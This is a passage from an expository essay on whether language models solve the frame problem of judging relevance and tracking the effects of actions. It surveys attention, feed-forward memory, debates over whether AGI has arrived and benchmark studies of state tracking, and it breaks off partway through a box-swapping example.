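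Attention still compares each token with every token available to it. If each token in a 1,000-token text can draw on itself and those before it, each head computes about 500,000 scores per layer. A text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many. This is practical because Vaswani and colleagues designed the calculation so that a computer can do the comparisons at the same time.

Softmax has some limitations as a measure of relevance. *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) observes that because the weights have to add up to 1, a model can't turn all of them down when no word deserves much attention. Irrelevant words can also crowd out a relevant one. If the relevant word has a score of 2 and all the others have a score of 0, it gets about 7% of the weight with 100 other words and less than 0.1% with 10,000.

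A score of 11 would give it 86% of the weight even among 10,000 others. But *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that a transformer with a finite vocabulary can't concentrate weight like this in texts of every length. If each head attends to the whole text, the weight on every word approaches zero as the text gets longer. The proof doesn't show whether this becomes a problem at the lengths used in practice, so it is a reason to test models on long documents rather than to give up on attention.

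### Knowledge stored in the weights

Attention covers only what is in the context window, which holds the user's request, any accompanying documents and whatever the model has written so far. The fact that cups sometimes have spoons in them probably isn't there. If the model has learned this fact, it is stored somewhere in the weights.

Researchers don't fully agree on where. One of the two main hypotheses in *The AI Hippocampus* (2026), a survey of memory in AI, is that transformers store knowledge in their feed-forward layers, which come after the attention layers. In the original transformer, such a layer computes:

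FFN(x) = max(0, xW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

x is the vector for the current word, and W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ are learned weights. We can read each column of W₁ as a key and the matching row of W₂ as its value. Multiplying x by W₁ scores the word against every key. The "max" sets negative scores to zero, and the layer multiplies each value by its score and adds up the results. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes this as a way of retrieving knowledge. Each of the original layers had 2,048 key-value pairs.

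*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) compares the process to how someone who hears "Paris" may think of the Eiffel Tower. The person doesn't go through a list of towers. In the network, the vector for "Paris" matches certain keys, and their values make "Eiffel Tower" more likely to come next. A single fact may depend on many key-value pairs in several layers, so the network has no list of beliefs to go through one by one.

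A feed-forward layer can consult everything it stores without taking too long, whereas Fodor's argument assumed that going through everything a mind believes would take far too long. The layer compares its input with every key in one large multiplication, which takes the same time whatever the subject is. Doubling the number of keys doubles the arithmetic, but parallel computers can handle that.

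A fact still has to match the current vector to have any effect. The word "neighbour" will bring up knowledge about houses and fences, but is unlikely to bring up the price of lemons. Fodor was most interested in unexpected connections like this one.

### Reasoning and tools

Developers now train the most capable models to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and Millière and Buckner report that this consistently improves results. Writing out the reasoning also gives a model more chances to find a relevant fact, because the text becomes part of the context and can bring up knowledge that the original question didn't.

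Suppose someone asks whether the neighbour is likely to be at home. The model might write that he grows lemons, and then that growers go to market when the price is good. The price of lemons is then an obvious thing to check. Similarly, R1 had the fact about the bomb in its memory, and would have found it by checking what else was on the wagon. Nobody has to give the model a rule about which questions to ask. Training can reward it for reaching right answers, which favours the intermediate steps that tend to lead to them.

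Tools also let a language model find facts that are in neither its context nor its weights. Someone had to think of bananas and mandolins before using Shanahan's search engine, but a language model can write the query itself, read the results and search again.

Some models can also operate a computer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, describes one that fills in forms, works through spreadsheets and moves between web pages. Such a model needn't predict everything a click will change, because it can check the screen afterwards. Brooks's robots dealt with moved furniture in much the same way.

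None of this helps if the model never thinks to look.

### Claims that general intelligence has arrived

Some people think that learning has already produced general intelligence. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said on a podcast that the company could see its GPT reasoning models leading all the way to AGI, and that this question was definitively answered. When OpenAI later launched GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026, Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* reported that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Forlini writes that he had once expected AGI to arrive in a single big moment, but now thought it had come piece by piece.

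It is hard to say what Brockman meant by AGI. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes him calling it a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". OpenAI's charter defines it more precisely as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Kahn, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*).

Others were sceptical, and the Australian magazine Information Age collected several reactions. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales was confident that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney objected to the charter's definition because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations on which Astra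 did very well, called the model meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", while suggesting that it was more or less here.

Brockman's statement is mainly evidence of what OpenAI's president believes, and he was promoting a product. A concept that he calls fuzzy can't be tested, and a launch briefing couldn't settle whether Astra outperforms people at most paid work. How OpenAI made the model does bear on the argument. The company trained Astra in its largest run so far, on more than 100,000 specialised chips. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits years of research as well as large investments, so the model didn't come from scaling alone, but making it didn't involve anyone writing down what is relevant to what.

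Four academics at the University of California San Diego had made a more careful case earlier in 2026. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argued in a comment in *Nature* that current language models already have general intelligence. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, their definition requires breadth, which means ability in many areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, which means doing well in those areas rather than engaging superficially. It doesn't require perfection or mastery of every task, which no person has, or a humanlike way of thinking.

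They sort the evidence into three levels:

- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and that the third is a higher standard than we apply to people. In Chen's words, "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too."

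This is a fair way to argue, because it holds machines to the standard we use for each other, but the conclusion depends on what that standard requires. Hendrycks and colleagues, who also compare AI with an educated adult, gave GPT-5 a score of only 57% in 2025. They counted abilities such as long-term memory, which Chen and his co-authors could class as inessential.

Some of the comment's replies to objections are better than others. The four answer the complaint that models make things up by saying that people have false memories and biases too. They answer the complaint that models have no body by saying that Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. But Hawking had grown up with a working body, and Dreyfus's claim was about how people come to see what matters in the first place. Hawking's example shows that intelligence can survive the loss of movement,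 which few people doubted. The models themselves are better evidence that intelligence can develop without a body.

### Whether networks inherit the problem

Long before language models, some philosophers argued that neural networks would have the same trouble as symbolic AI. In *Connectionism, systematicity, and the frame problem*, Haselager and Van Rappard (1998) examined the claim that symbolic systems could not solve the frame problem but networks could easily manage it. The claim drew on the idea of intrinsic representations, whose own structure makes them behave like the things they represent. In a scale model of a kitchen, for example, moving the model cup also moves the spoon inside it, without any rule about spoons.

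Neural networks looked promising for solving the frame problem because they use distributed representations, in which each item is a pattern across many units and each unit takes part in many patterns. Haselager and Van Rappard doubted that such patterns could hold large amounts of complexly structured information, or that the small networks of the time would still work when scaled up to a realistic size. They concluded that the frame problem was "no less serious" for networks than for classical cognitive science.

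In 1998 it was reasonable to doubt that neural networks could represent enough complex structure. Language models now work with long documents and computer programs, which have plenty of it. If networks still have a frame problem, it isn't because they can't represent enough.

Richard Samuels made a different argument in *Classical computationalism and the many problems of cognitive relevance* (2010), where he defended the classical picture, in which the mind computes with symbols. He argued that some of the relevance problems critics raise assume that people are far better at finding what matters than they are, and that others rest on implausible ideas about what the classical picture involves. The rest, he argued, are hard research questions that any account of cognition has to answer. If he is right, replacing symbols with networks doesn't remove those questions.

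Someone who favours learning can reply that a trained network finds what is relevant, whether or not anyone can explain what makes it relevant. Samuels's point is still a reason not to treat the network as an explanation. The formula for attention gives the form of the calculation, but the content is in billions of learned numbers. Nobody can look at those numbers and say in general why the bomb should get a high score and the colour of the walls a low one. Bergen, one of the four authors in *Nature*, accepts that "we do not understand why we were successful."

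So learning may let a system find what is relevant without anyone having a theory of how it does so. It does remove the logical frame problem for these systems, because nobody has to write axioms for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the wider problem owes much of its philosophical importance to the assumption that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations. The problem is therefore less worrying for people who never shared that assumption.

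### Relevance outside the training data

The most common objection today is that what a network has learned about relevance holds only for cases like those it trained on. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* argues that networks still face the frame problem because they interpolate, meaning they handle new cases that are similar to the training examples, rather than extrapolate to cases where the training data gives little or no support.

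Millière and Buckner give the example of a trick question: which is heavier, a kilogram of metal or a kilogram of feathers? Models that solve advanced mathematics problems have failed on slight variations of it. For example, a model asked to compare one kilogram of metal with two kilograms of feathers might still answer that they weigh the same. The model would then have failed to judge relevance in a very simple case, because the familiar wording influenced its answer more than the one word that mattered.

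People make similar mistakes. They are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, and language models show the same bias. But the comparison is only partly convincing, because people who can write advanced proofs don't often get simple questions about feathers wrong. The models' mistakes are harder to anticipate because they occur in stranger places than ours.

Experiments that control what a network learns from provide better evidence against the objection. Researchers trained models only on sentences in which the subject stood right next to its verb. The models still made subject and verb agree in new sentences where many words separated them. In another experiment, a transformer learned to follow chains of variables in short programs, where a might equal 5, b equal a and c equal b. It began with shallow rules of thumb and later developed a general procedure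 that worked whatever the letters and numbers were. Both results go beyond matching new cases to memorised ones.

It is also hard to say what counts as outside the training data when that data includes much of the internet. A new sentence may be very similar to the training text in grammar but very different in subject. Without some measure of similarity, a critic can dismiss any success as interpolation. OpenAI reports that Astra helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The solutions can't have been in its training data, though the techniques may have been.

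A model can also learn a general procedure and still fail to use it. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that language models develop a mechanism for syllogisms that works regardless of subject, but that knowledge stored elsewhere in the network can override it when the logical conclusion is false. The critics are therefore right that learned relevance can be unreliable, but wrong if they think a network can learn nothing more general than its examples.

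*Machines of Meaning* (2024) makes a narrower version of the objection, which it calls the "prediction frame problem". It argues that models learn from a fixed body of data and can't adapt by learning a little at a time, while people keep using language in new ways and for new purposes. This overlooks how much a model can pick up from its context. If a user invents a word and explains it, the model can use the word correctly for the rest of the conversation. But the conversation doesn't change the model's weights, and the model discards its working memory of the text afterwards. A new employee who finds that the cups in one office always have spoons in them will expect spoons there next week, but a model that learns this in one conversation can't use that fact in the next unless it has kept a note or someone has trained it again.

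## The view that general intelligence still needs new ideas

Some of the best-known people in AI think that more computing power and data can't close gaps like this, and that general intelligence needs at least one more idea. Few of them want to go back to writing axioms by hand, and some helped invent the neural networks they now criticise.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of AGI forecasting, calls this arguably the central disagreement in the field. It separates the question of whether scaling will keep making models better from the question of whether the abilities it improves will ever be enough for general intelligence. The people in this section mostly disagree with the optimists about the second question, so continued improvement from scaling doesn't prove them wrong.

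### Sutskever on generalisation

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview published by Patel, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". To generalise is to do well on cases that differ from the ones in training.

Ojha's *Ilya Declares the End of the Scaling Era* reports Sutskever's comparison of two students. One has memorised every trick for winning programming contests. The other has practised much less but "has it", and copes better with unfamiliar, open-ended work. Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student. They score very well on hard coding tests but introduce a second bug when they fix a simple one. More practice would teach the first student more tricks without turning him into the second, which is roughly why Sutskever doesn't expect a hundredfold increase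 in scale to transform everything.

Sutskever also thinks people misjudged what to aim for. *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) reproduces his remark that a human being is not an AGI, because a human lacks a huge amount of knowledge and relies on continual learning instead. He pictures a superintelligence as a very bright 15-year-old who knows little and is eager to learn a job.

Poor generalisation is partly the relevance problem. A model that gives the stock answer about metal and feathers has failed to pick out the word that matters, and a programmer who applies a contest trick where it doesn't fit has made the same kind of mistake. Continual learning is a separate problem. A man who can't form new memories may still recognise what matters in front of him, but he can't build on what he learned last week.

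The bug example is also becoming outdated. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 80% success on software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours, twice as long as the best model had managed a few weeks before. A model that can do this is unlikely to be unable to fix a simple bug. The result doesn't refute Sutskever's comparison, though, because programming is what the first student practised most.

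### Chollet on learning new skills

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, builds a similar complaint into his definition of intelligence. His 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defines it as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. If two players start with the same knowledge of chess, and one needs 200 games to become strong while the other needs 20 million to reach the same level, the first is far more intelligent by this definition. Scaling mostly adds experience, so it can raise skill without making learning more efficient.

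Chollet would prefer a system that handles a new task by assembling a small program for it on the spot, with a neural network guiding the search for that program. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, repeats his 2024 remark that overemphasis on language models had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years.

That remark looks weaker now. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, according to OpenAI. Toby Walsh told Information Age that this test measures "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", which is close to what Chollet said was missing. Work on language models evidently didn't lead away from those abilities. It is less clear that scaling alone would have produced them, since Astra also depended on new research.

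The gap Chollet describes is the closest in this section to the relevance problem. Someone learning an unfamiliar game without instructions must first find out which objects matter and which are decoration. But everything in a game is on the screen, whereas in Fodor's example the price of lemons could be anywhere among the things a person knows.

### LeCun on models of the physical world

Early in 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the news agency AFP that "just scaling up" language models would not lead to human-level AI (Fortune, 2025). He has long argued that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. For example, long before she can read, a baby learns that an unsupported cup falls, but few writers mention it.

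He wants machines to learn a world model, mostly from video and other sensory data. In its simplest form this is a function that predicts the next state of the world from the present state s and an action a:

next state = f(s, a)

A machine with a good f could try out several plans internally and choose the one with the best outcome. The function does the same job as result(p, σ, s) in the situation calculus, except that the machine learns it from examples.

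Predicting every detail of a video is hopeless, since nobody can say how each leaf on a tree will flutter. LeCun's design therefore turns the scene into a shorter description and predicts only the next description. Training favours descriptions that the machine can predict, so they tend to leave out the fluttering.

A good f would deal with the logical frame problem, because it would have to predict that the teapot stays where it is when the cup moves. It would solve only part of the relevance problem, because being predictable isn't the same as being relevant. The colour of the walls is easy to predict but was no use to R1D1, while the gambler cares only about the fall of the dice, which is unpredictable. Even with perfect predictions, the robot would have to pick out the one about the bomb.

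It is also unclear whether the world model has to be designed. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), written at Google DeepMind, lists robust internal world models as a key research direction for AI agents, but allows for either their "integration" or "reliable emergence". The network that learned Othello from lists of moves is a small example of emergence, though a 64-square board is much easier to model than a kitchen.

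### Marcus on symbols

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has campaigned for nearly a decade for neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols. He too thinks the missing piece is a world model, but he wants one that a program can read and update like a database, with entries for particular things, their properties and their relationships. He argued in *How to Rethink A.I*, published in The New York Times in 2025, that more data improves language models only to a degree, and that even very large ones don't fully understand the concepts they are exposed to. In *GPT-5* (Marcus, 2025), published that August, he called OpenAI's new model "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming".

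One of Marcus's favourite pieces of evidence is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, using a third peg as a resting place. The player must move one disc at a time and never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten. A short conventional program can solve the puzzle for any number of discs. In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus recalls a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers found that language models solved small versions but failed completely on larger ones.

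Failure on the larger puzzles is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can fail them even if it has the right procedure. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time will finish the three-disc puzzle in 99% of attempts but the ten-disc puzzle in only 36%. The failures do show the advantage of keeping an exact record outside the network.

Marcus's tone changed when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. In a "hot take" linked and quoted in the forum thread *On Progress Toward AGI*, he wrote that Astra seemed to be a genuine advance, and that it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product explicitly create and manipulate symbolic world models during some of its most impressive computations.

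He called this take "VERY tentative" and said the key question was how robust the ability is. He expected Astra to do best where answers can be checked, and to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. He also asked how it would do on ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had bet on at the end of 2024, since he knew of no AI that had managed any of them. One task is to watch a new film, follow the plot twists and know when to laugh. This is a decent test of relevance, because a good twist changes which earlier scenes matter.

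Marcus has argued that a capable machine needs explicit symbolic models, and Astra supports this if it works as he describes. He has also argued that scaling up language models won't produce such a machine. Astra supports that claim too if OpenAI's engineers built the symbolic machinery in. But if the network learned to write symbolic models because doing so led to right answers in training, then it learned what Marcus thought people would have to add. Marcus himself says little is known about how the system works, so it's too early for him to claim the second point.

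An explicit model also brings back the logical frame problem, though in a form that programmers know how to handle. In an ordinary program, a variable keeps its value until an instruction changes it, much as STRIPS left alone every fact that wasn't on the delete list. The remaining problem is choosing the variables. The rules of the Tower of Hanoi provide them, since only the discs and pegs matter. In a kitchen, something has to decide that the spoon gets a variable and the pattern on the saucer doesn't, and Marcus's proposal leaves that decision to the network.

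### Hassabis on one or two innovations

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a milder view. The blog post *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". He says his company's effort is half scaling and half innovation, and he is betting that AGI will need both. In interviews in 2025 he named several gaps: models couldn't keep learning after training, were poor at long-term planning, and were inconsistent. The same model could win a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad and get a much simpler problem wrong.

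Most of these are not instances of the frame problem. Long-term planning comes closest, since a planner has to guess which of today's actions will still matter in a year. Inconsistency can result from judging relevance badly, as in the feathers example, but it can also have simpler causes, such as an error in arithmetic.

It's also unclear how new an idea has to be to count as a breakthrough. *From AGI to ASI* describes the current paradigm as training a large transformer on human-made data, fine-tuning it in several stages and then freezing its weights. It distinguishes "evolutions" of this recipe, which many people are already working on, from "paradigm shifts" such as a completely new architecture. According to the paper, human-level AGI will need some of the evolutions, but paradigm shifts are likely to come only if the evolutions reach a ceiling.

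As the blog post points out, researchers were already saying that something more was needed when GPT-4 came out, and reasoning models and tool use have arrived since. Both were new methods that scaling up GPT-4 alone would not have produced. So when Greg Brockman says that GPT reasoning models lead all the way to AGI, he is relying on at least one idea that came after pure scaling. On the broad definition of a breakthrough used here, Hassabis and Brockman may disagree less about the need for new methods than about whether the last necessary one has already arrived.

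### What other researchers think

People who say that most researchers side with the sceptics usually cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. The survey asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, and 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely", according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

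The society published the results in March 2025 in AAAI (2025), its report on the future of AI research. About 20% of the 475 respondents were students. In all, about 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, while 53% were in North America. Respondents could choose which topics to answer questions on; 31% answered those on embodied AI, and slightly over 55% answered those on reasoning. If the share who answered the AGI questions was in that range, the 76% represents about 110 to 200 people.

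The sample may also have leaned towards views like Marcus's. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought human-level reasoning would require AI techniques to be at least half symbolic. The question about current approaches covered all of them, not only language models. Respondents weren't asked how big the missing idea was, so those who expected one more improvement in training could have ticked "very unlikely" along with those who expected a scientific revolution.

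Most importantly, the survey predates every model released in 2026, and nobody seems to have asked a similar group the same question since. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, and the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. But this figure doesn't separate experts who expect scaling to be enough from those who expect someone to find the missing idea by then.

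The newsletter The Attack Surface describes interviews about whether AI will speed up its own development. Of the 21 people who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected scaling trends to continue until AI could match the labour of human AI researchers. This split is much more even than 76%, but the group is tiny and the question is different. The most common reason for doubting that AI would soon improve itself was that general intelligence may need a sudden breakthrough.

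The most recent statement comes from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, which asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *Stanford AI100 report* (Constantin, 2026) describes the study's third report, from November 2026. The 12 panellists wrote that scaling had driven the main advances of the past five years but was running short of new high-quality data, and that computing power for the leading models cost too much. They expect further progress to come from better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. This is mainly a judgement about what developers can afford, and it leaves open whether scaling would be enough if data and chips were free. The panel also isn't fully independent of the 2025 report, which its chair, Michael Wooldridge, helped to write.

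### An argument from complexity theory

All the arguments so far depend on what models happen to do badly, but some researchers make a much stronger claim. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", so that any AI built in the short run is at best a "decoy".

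A problem is intractable if the time needed to solve it grows too fast as the problem gets larger. If a method takes n³ steps for a problem of size n, a problem of size 100 takes a million steps. If it takes 2ⁿ steps, the same problem takes about 10³⁰, and a computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof before criticising it. It imagines an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under highly idealised conditions. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

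Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those that would be suitable in situation s. The fraction is the chance of picking a suitable behaviour at random. The small margin ε(n) may shrink as the length n of the situation's description grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some power of n. Suppose there are 1,000 behaviours, 10 of them suitable, and n is 100. Random choice succeeds 1% of the time, so with a margin of 1/n², Dr Ingenia's program would need to succeed only 1.01% of the time. She also doesn't have to find such a program every time she tries.

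The proof then links her task to Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that complexity theorists already regard as intractable. The problem supplies strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and guarantees that either some short, efficient program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Solving the problem means determining which is true.

Suppose Dr Ingenia had a fast method for learning human behaviour. Someone could give it the labelled strings instead. If it returned a program that predicted the labels of fresh examples better than chance, the first case would hold, and if it kept failing, the second would. Her method would therefore solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and her co-authors conclude that no such method exists.

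Guerzhoy objects that the meaning of D changes halfway through the argument. At first, D is the distribution of human situations and behaviour, but the last step works only if the method can also learn from any other distribution that a computer can sample from in a reasonable time. Nobody has shown that a method for learning human behaviour would have to do that. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, people's chess moves follow the rules of chess. The labels in Perfect-vs-Chance, however, might come from something like a cryptographic code, designed so that nobody can work backwards from its output.

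He shows that something must be wrong with the argument by applying it to a different task. The mathematics uses no facts about people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection, and prove that no machine can learn to classify those photographs. Machines learned to do so in 2012. The same argument would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones.

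This rebuttal works. The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew, but general intelligence doesn't require learning everything. Fodor's argument has a similar weakness, because it also sets a standard that people don't meet.

Guerzhoy also explains why the proof would be hard to repair. A repair would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to allow for inductive biases, the built-in tendencies that make a network better at learning some patterns than others. For example, networks designed for images learn photographs easily because their structure suits that kind of data, but they would do badly on arbitrary data. The proof doesn't rule out an equally suitable structure for human behaviour, though Guerzhoy doesn't claim that one exists or that anyone would find it.

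## Do today's models keep track of what an action changes?

A language model has no frame axioms or delete lists, but people can still test it on the kind of problem that McCarthy and Hayes wanted a program to solve, by describing a small world, listing some actions and asking what is true at the end. If the model reports a change that none of the actions caused, it has failed to track what the actions left unchanged, which is what frame axioms were for.

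The five views suggest different results. A program that applies Reiter's axioms to a correct description never makes such mistakes, so logicians would expect a model to do best when it imitates such a program or uses one to track the changes. If learning removes the problem, the mistakes should become rarer as models improve, without anyone adding rules. Marcus would expect them to continue, especially on long lists of actions, unless the system keeps an explicit record. Success would not have impressed Dreyfus, because these puzzles are micro-worlds that early AI could already handle. Little follows from Fodor's argument, since a puzzle that states all the relevant facts doesn't test whether a model can find them.

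### A route to the library

Shoko Oka, an independent researcher, tested 13 language models on the frame problem in June 2025. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, each model plays a guide in a city where ten things are happening, including a car breakdown, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, a free ice cream giveaway at a shopping mall, and mimosa in bloom. When a user wants to go to the library, the model has to say which facts affect the route, which it can ignore, and which way to go. It then has to revise its plan because the path near the café closes and the user also wants to take a train to a museum after the library.

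Each model answered five times. GPT-4o graded the answers on six criteria, each worth ten points, such as picking out relevant information and adapting to the changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6 out of 60, GPT-4o itself 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The other nine were small open models. The best of them, Microsoft's Phi-3, averaged 28.0, and six scored 10 or less. Much stronger models have since replaced all the leading ones.

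The scores are weak evidence even about the models of 2025. GPT-4o ranked o3 above itself, so it didn't obviously favour its own answers, but no human graders checked its marks. It gave 28 points to Phi-3 and only 19 to a compressed version, although Oka describes their answers as the same on the surface. The prompt also has no map and doesn't give the location of the library or the unstable building, so there is no best route to find, and the grader can only judge whether the explanation sounds sensible.

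More importantly, the prompt lists ten facts and asks which matter, so it doesn't test whether a model would consider them unprompted. Dennett's first robot blew up because nothing prompted it to consider the bomb. Similarly, a model can write that people should keep away from an unstable building and still overlook one while working on something else. The task also mostly tests judgments of relevance. Only the closed path and the extra trip test whether a model updates its picture of a situation.

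### Moving crates one action at a time

*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) used questions with definite answers from three existing collections. TRAC is about stacking blocks, with at most five actions. ActionReasoningBench covers seven small worlds, with up to 19 actions. ACPBench covers several more, and *ProRAC* used six of them. In one world, Depots, trucks carry crates between depots, and hoists lift the crates on and off pallets. A question might be whether crate 0 still has nothing on top of it after truck 2 drives from depot 1 to depot 0.

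They compared asking the whole question at once with a method that updates the state step by step:

1. The model picks out the starting state, the list of actions and the question.
2. In a separate request for each action, it checks that the action is possible and writes out the new state of every object.
3. It answers the question from the final state.

The model does all of this in English, without a logic program. But a person first writes down what each action requires and what it changes, so the method starts from a list of effects, as Reiter's did.

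These are some of the results, as percentages of correct answers:

| World and task | Model | Whole question at once | Step-by-step updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAC, outcome of the actions | GPT-4o | 94.7 | 100 |
| Depots, tracking the state | GPT-4o | 73.7 | 94.7 |
| Mystery, effects of an action | GPT-4o | 45.5 | 91.3 |
| Mystery, effects of an action | DeepSeek-V3 | 52.2 | 100 |
| Grippers, effects of an action | GPT-4o-mini | 84.6 | 59.6 |
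| Visitall, tracking the state | GPT-4o | 80.0 | 53.3 |

On ACPBench's true-or-false questions about what an action does, all three models scored at least 80% without help, so they had little room to improve.

Updating sometimes made results worse, as the last two rows show. GPT-4o-mini is a small model, and a mistake in one step carries over into all the later ones. For Visitall, Wu and Liu blame the starting description, which lists every connection between locations. The model has to process all these connections at every step, even though they never change. This is much like Thielscher's inferential frame problem.

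Wu and Liu sorted the mistakes into types that match three classical problems:

- **Frame errors.** An object that the action didn't affect changes anyway, or one that it did affect stays as it was. A model would make this error if it drove truck 2 to another depot and then reported that crate 0 had moved to a different pallet.
- **Ramification errors**, where the model misses an indirect effect. It takes one block off another and puts it on the table. It records that the block on the table has nothing on top of it, but doesn't realise that this is now true of the other block too.
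- **Qualification errors**, where it gets wrong what an action requires. In Depots, a hoist can load a crate it is holding into any truck at the same place. A model would make this error if it ruled out the loading because the truck already had a crate in it. GPT-4o-mini was especially prone to adding conditions of its own.

Wu and Liu conclude that the three problems still pose serious difficulties for language models. The models' mistakes have a different cause from those of logic programs, though they look the same. A logic program without the right frame axiom can't conclude that the crate stayed put, whereas GPT-4o usually gets this right but sometimes doesn't. In a real depot, it would also be sensible to check whether the truck had room.

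ActionReasoningBench also had mistakes. It marks one 19-action plan as possible, even though the plan has a hoist put down a crate it isn't holding. Wu and Liu corrected the errors they noticed but couldn't check every question, so small differences between the scores don't mean much.

### Newer models on similar tests

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 came out in 2024, so these scores are old. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models on a harder version of ACPBench, in which a model writes its own answer instead of choosing one. Each of the eight tasks has 130 questions. With written reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B scored 76.2% on working out the state that results from an action and 93.1% on checking a plan. It scored only 39.2% on listing every action possible in a given state, since leaving out a single action makes the answer wrong.

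Larger models and models that reasoned in writing did better at working out what an action does. Neither size nor written reasoning helped much with questions about which situations are reachable at all. Those questions require a search through many possible futures, so they test planning more than keeping track of changes.

In the same study, researchers trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether a proposed answer was correct. On questions about resulting states, the classifier was right 88% of the time. In 45% of cases, it was right when the model's own judgement was wrong. The model apparently often had information about the new state but failed to use it.

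Huang and colleagues didn't test any of the leading companies' proprietary models, which may do considerably better. *PlanBench*, another collection of problems, requires complete plans. A single impossible step makes a plan invalid, so a model has to keep track of what earlier actions changed. According to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of these problems without help, and its average differed by only 0.1 points within a system that used a formal planning language. GPT-5.4 did much worse on its own, but with the formal system it solved every problem in three of the sets and over 90% in the fourth. Another paper makes a similar claim about the best models in its title, *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025).

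These results favour the learning view on short, clearly stated problems, since Gemini received no frame axioms. The logicians' methods still helped GPT-5.4 a great deal. None of these studies includes GPT-6 Astra or its late-2026 rivals.

### Swapping objects between boxes

There is also a theoretical reason to expect trouble with long lists of changes. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so if it has to answer immediately, it can do only a fixed number of steps one after another, however long the question is.

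Suppose five boxes each contain one object, and someone makes three swaps:

| | Box A | Box B | Box C | Box D | Box E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | key | coin | ring | pen | cup |
| After swapping A and B | coin | key | ring | pen | cup |
| After swapping B and C | coin | ring | key | pen | cup |
| After swapping A and C | key | ring | coin | pen | cup |

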